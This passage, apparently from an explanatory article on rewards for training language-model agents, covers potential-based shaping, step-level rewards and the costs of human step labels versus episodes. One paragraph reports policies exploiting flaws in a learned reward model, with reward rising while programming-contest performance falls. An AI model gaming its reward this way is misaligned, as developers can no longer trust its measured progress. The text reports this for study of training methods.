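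One safe method is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a progress score instead of the activity itself. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3, and if it later falls back to 0.2, the agent loses 0.3. As long as every episode starts and ends at fixed scores, these rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best. Using advantages as rewards, as Jia and colleagues recommend, is safe for a similar reason.

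Another problem with learned step rewards, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is that a policy trained directly on them can exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. *RSPO* (2026) notes that step rewards may also conflict with the outcome. DeepSeek's report gives a clear example of exploitation, although the reward model scored helpfulness, not steps. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming contests fell.

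According to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, outcome-only credit can reinforce invalid or repeated tool calls when an agent succeeds despite them. The model's developers therefore reduce the credit for such steps in successful episodes but leave the penalties for failed episodes unchanged. The outcome still decides whether an episode counts as a success, so an agent gets no reward for valid steps in an episode that fails.

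### The price of a step label and the price of an episode

Training R1-Zero cost about $202,000, assuming each processor rented for $2 per hour and excluding the cost of the base model. That is about 4 cents for each of its 5.3 million episodes. A human label for a single step would cost about 17 cents, or as much as four episodes, if a grader earned $30 per hour and took 20 seconds per step (illustrative figures).

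Whether outcome-only or step-level rewards give more information per dollar depends on how often the agent succeeds. The table shows the cost per bit of information for the earlier task, in which an agent must get 50 steps right, assuming a grader reads each attempt up to the first mistake. It first uses R1-Zero's price per episode and then $1, which might be more realistic for an agent that uses tools for a long time.

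| | 90% accuracy per step | 98% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4-cent episodes, outcome only | $0.81 | $0.04 |
| 4-cent episodes, first mistake marked | $0.36 | $1.19 |
| $1 episodes, outcome only | $21 | $1.06 |
| $1 episodes, first mistake marked | $0.57 | $1.40 |

Paying a grader is worthwhile at 90 per cent accuracy, where successes are rare, especially if episodes are expensive. At 98 per cent, with cheap episodes, a bit of information from a grader costs 30 times as much as one from the outcome, partly because the grader reads about 32 steps per attempt instead of 10. These comparisons are rough because an agent can't use every bit equally well.

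Developers can spread the cost of labeling by using the labels to train a reward model, which can score any number of episodes. At 17 cents each, the 800,000 labels of Lightman and colleagues would cost about $133,000, or two-thirds of the price of R1-Zero's training. To recover that cost in a single run of that size, the reward model would have to cut the number of episodes by at least two-thirds, not counting the computation it uses. The labels are a better investment if the reward model works for several runs. But if the policy learns to exploit it, developers need more labels to cover the new kinds of mistake.

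In their small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling convincing wrong solutions was 2.6 times as useful as labeling randomly chosen solutions.

Rollouts can replace human graders, but they aren't necessarily cheaper. Estimating the value of each step in a 50-step attempt from eight rollouts per step takes about as many steps as 200 full episodes. At R1-Zero's price, that costs about $7.50 per attempt, compared with $1.66 for a human grader to mark the first mistake of an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. The rollouts would also provide little information about that agent's early steps, because even after a correct first step, only about one rollout in 175 would succeed.
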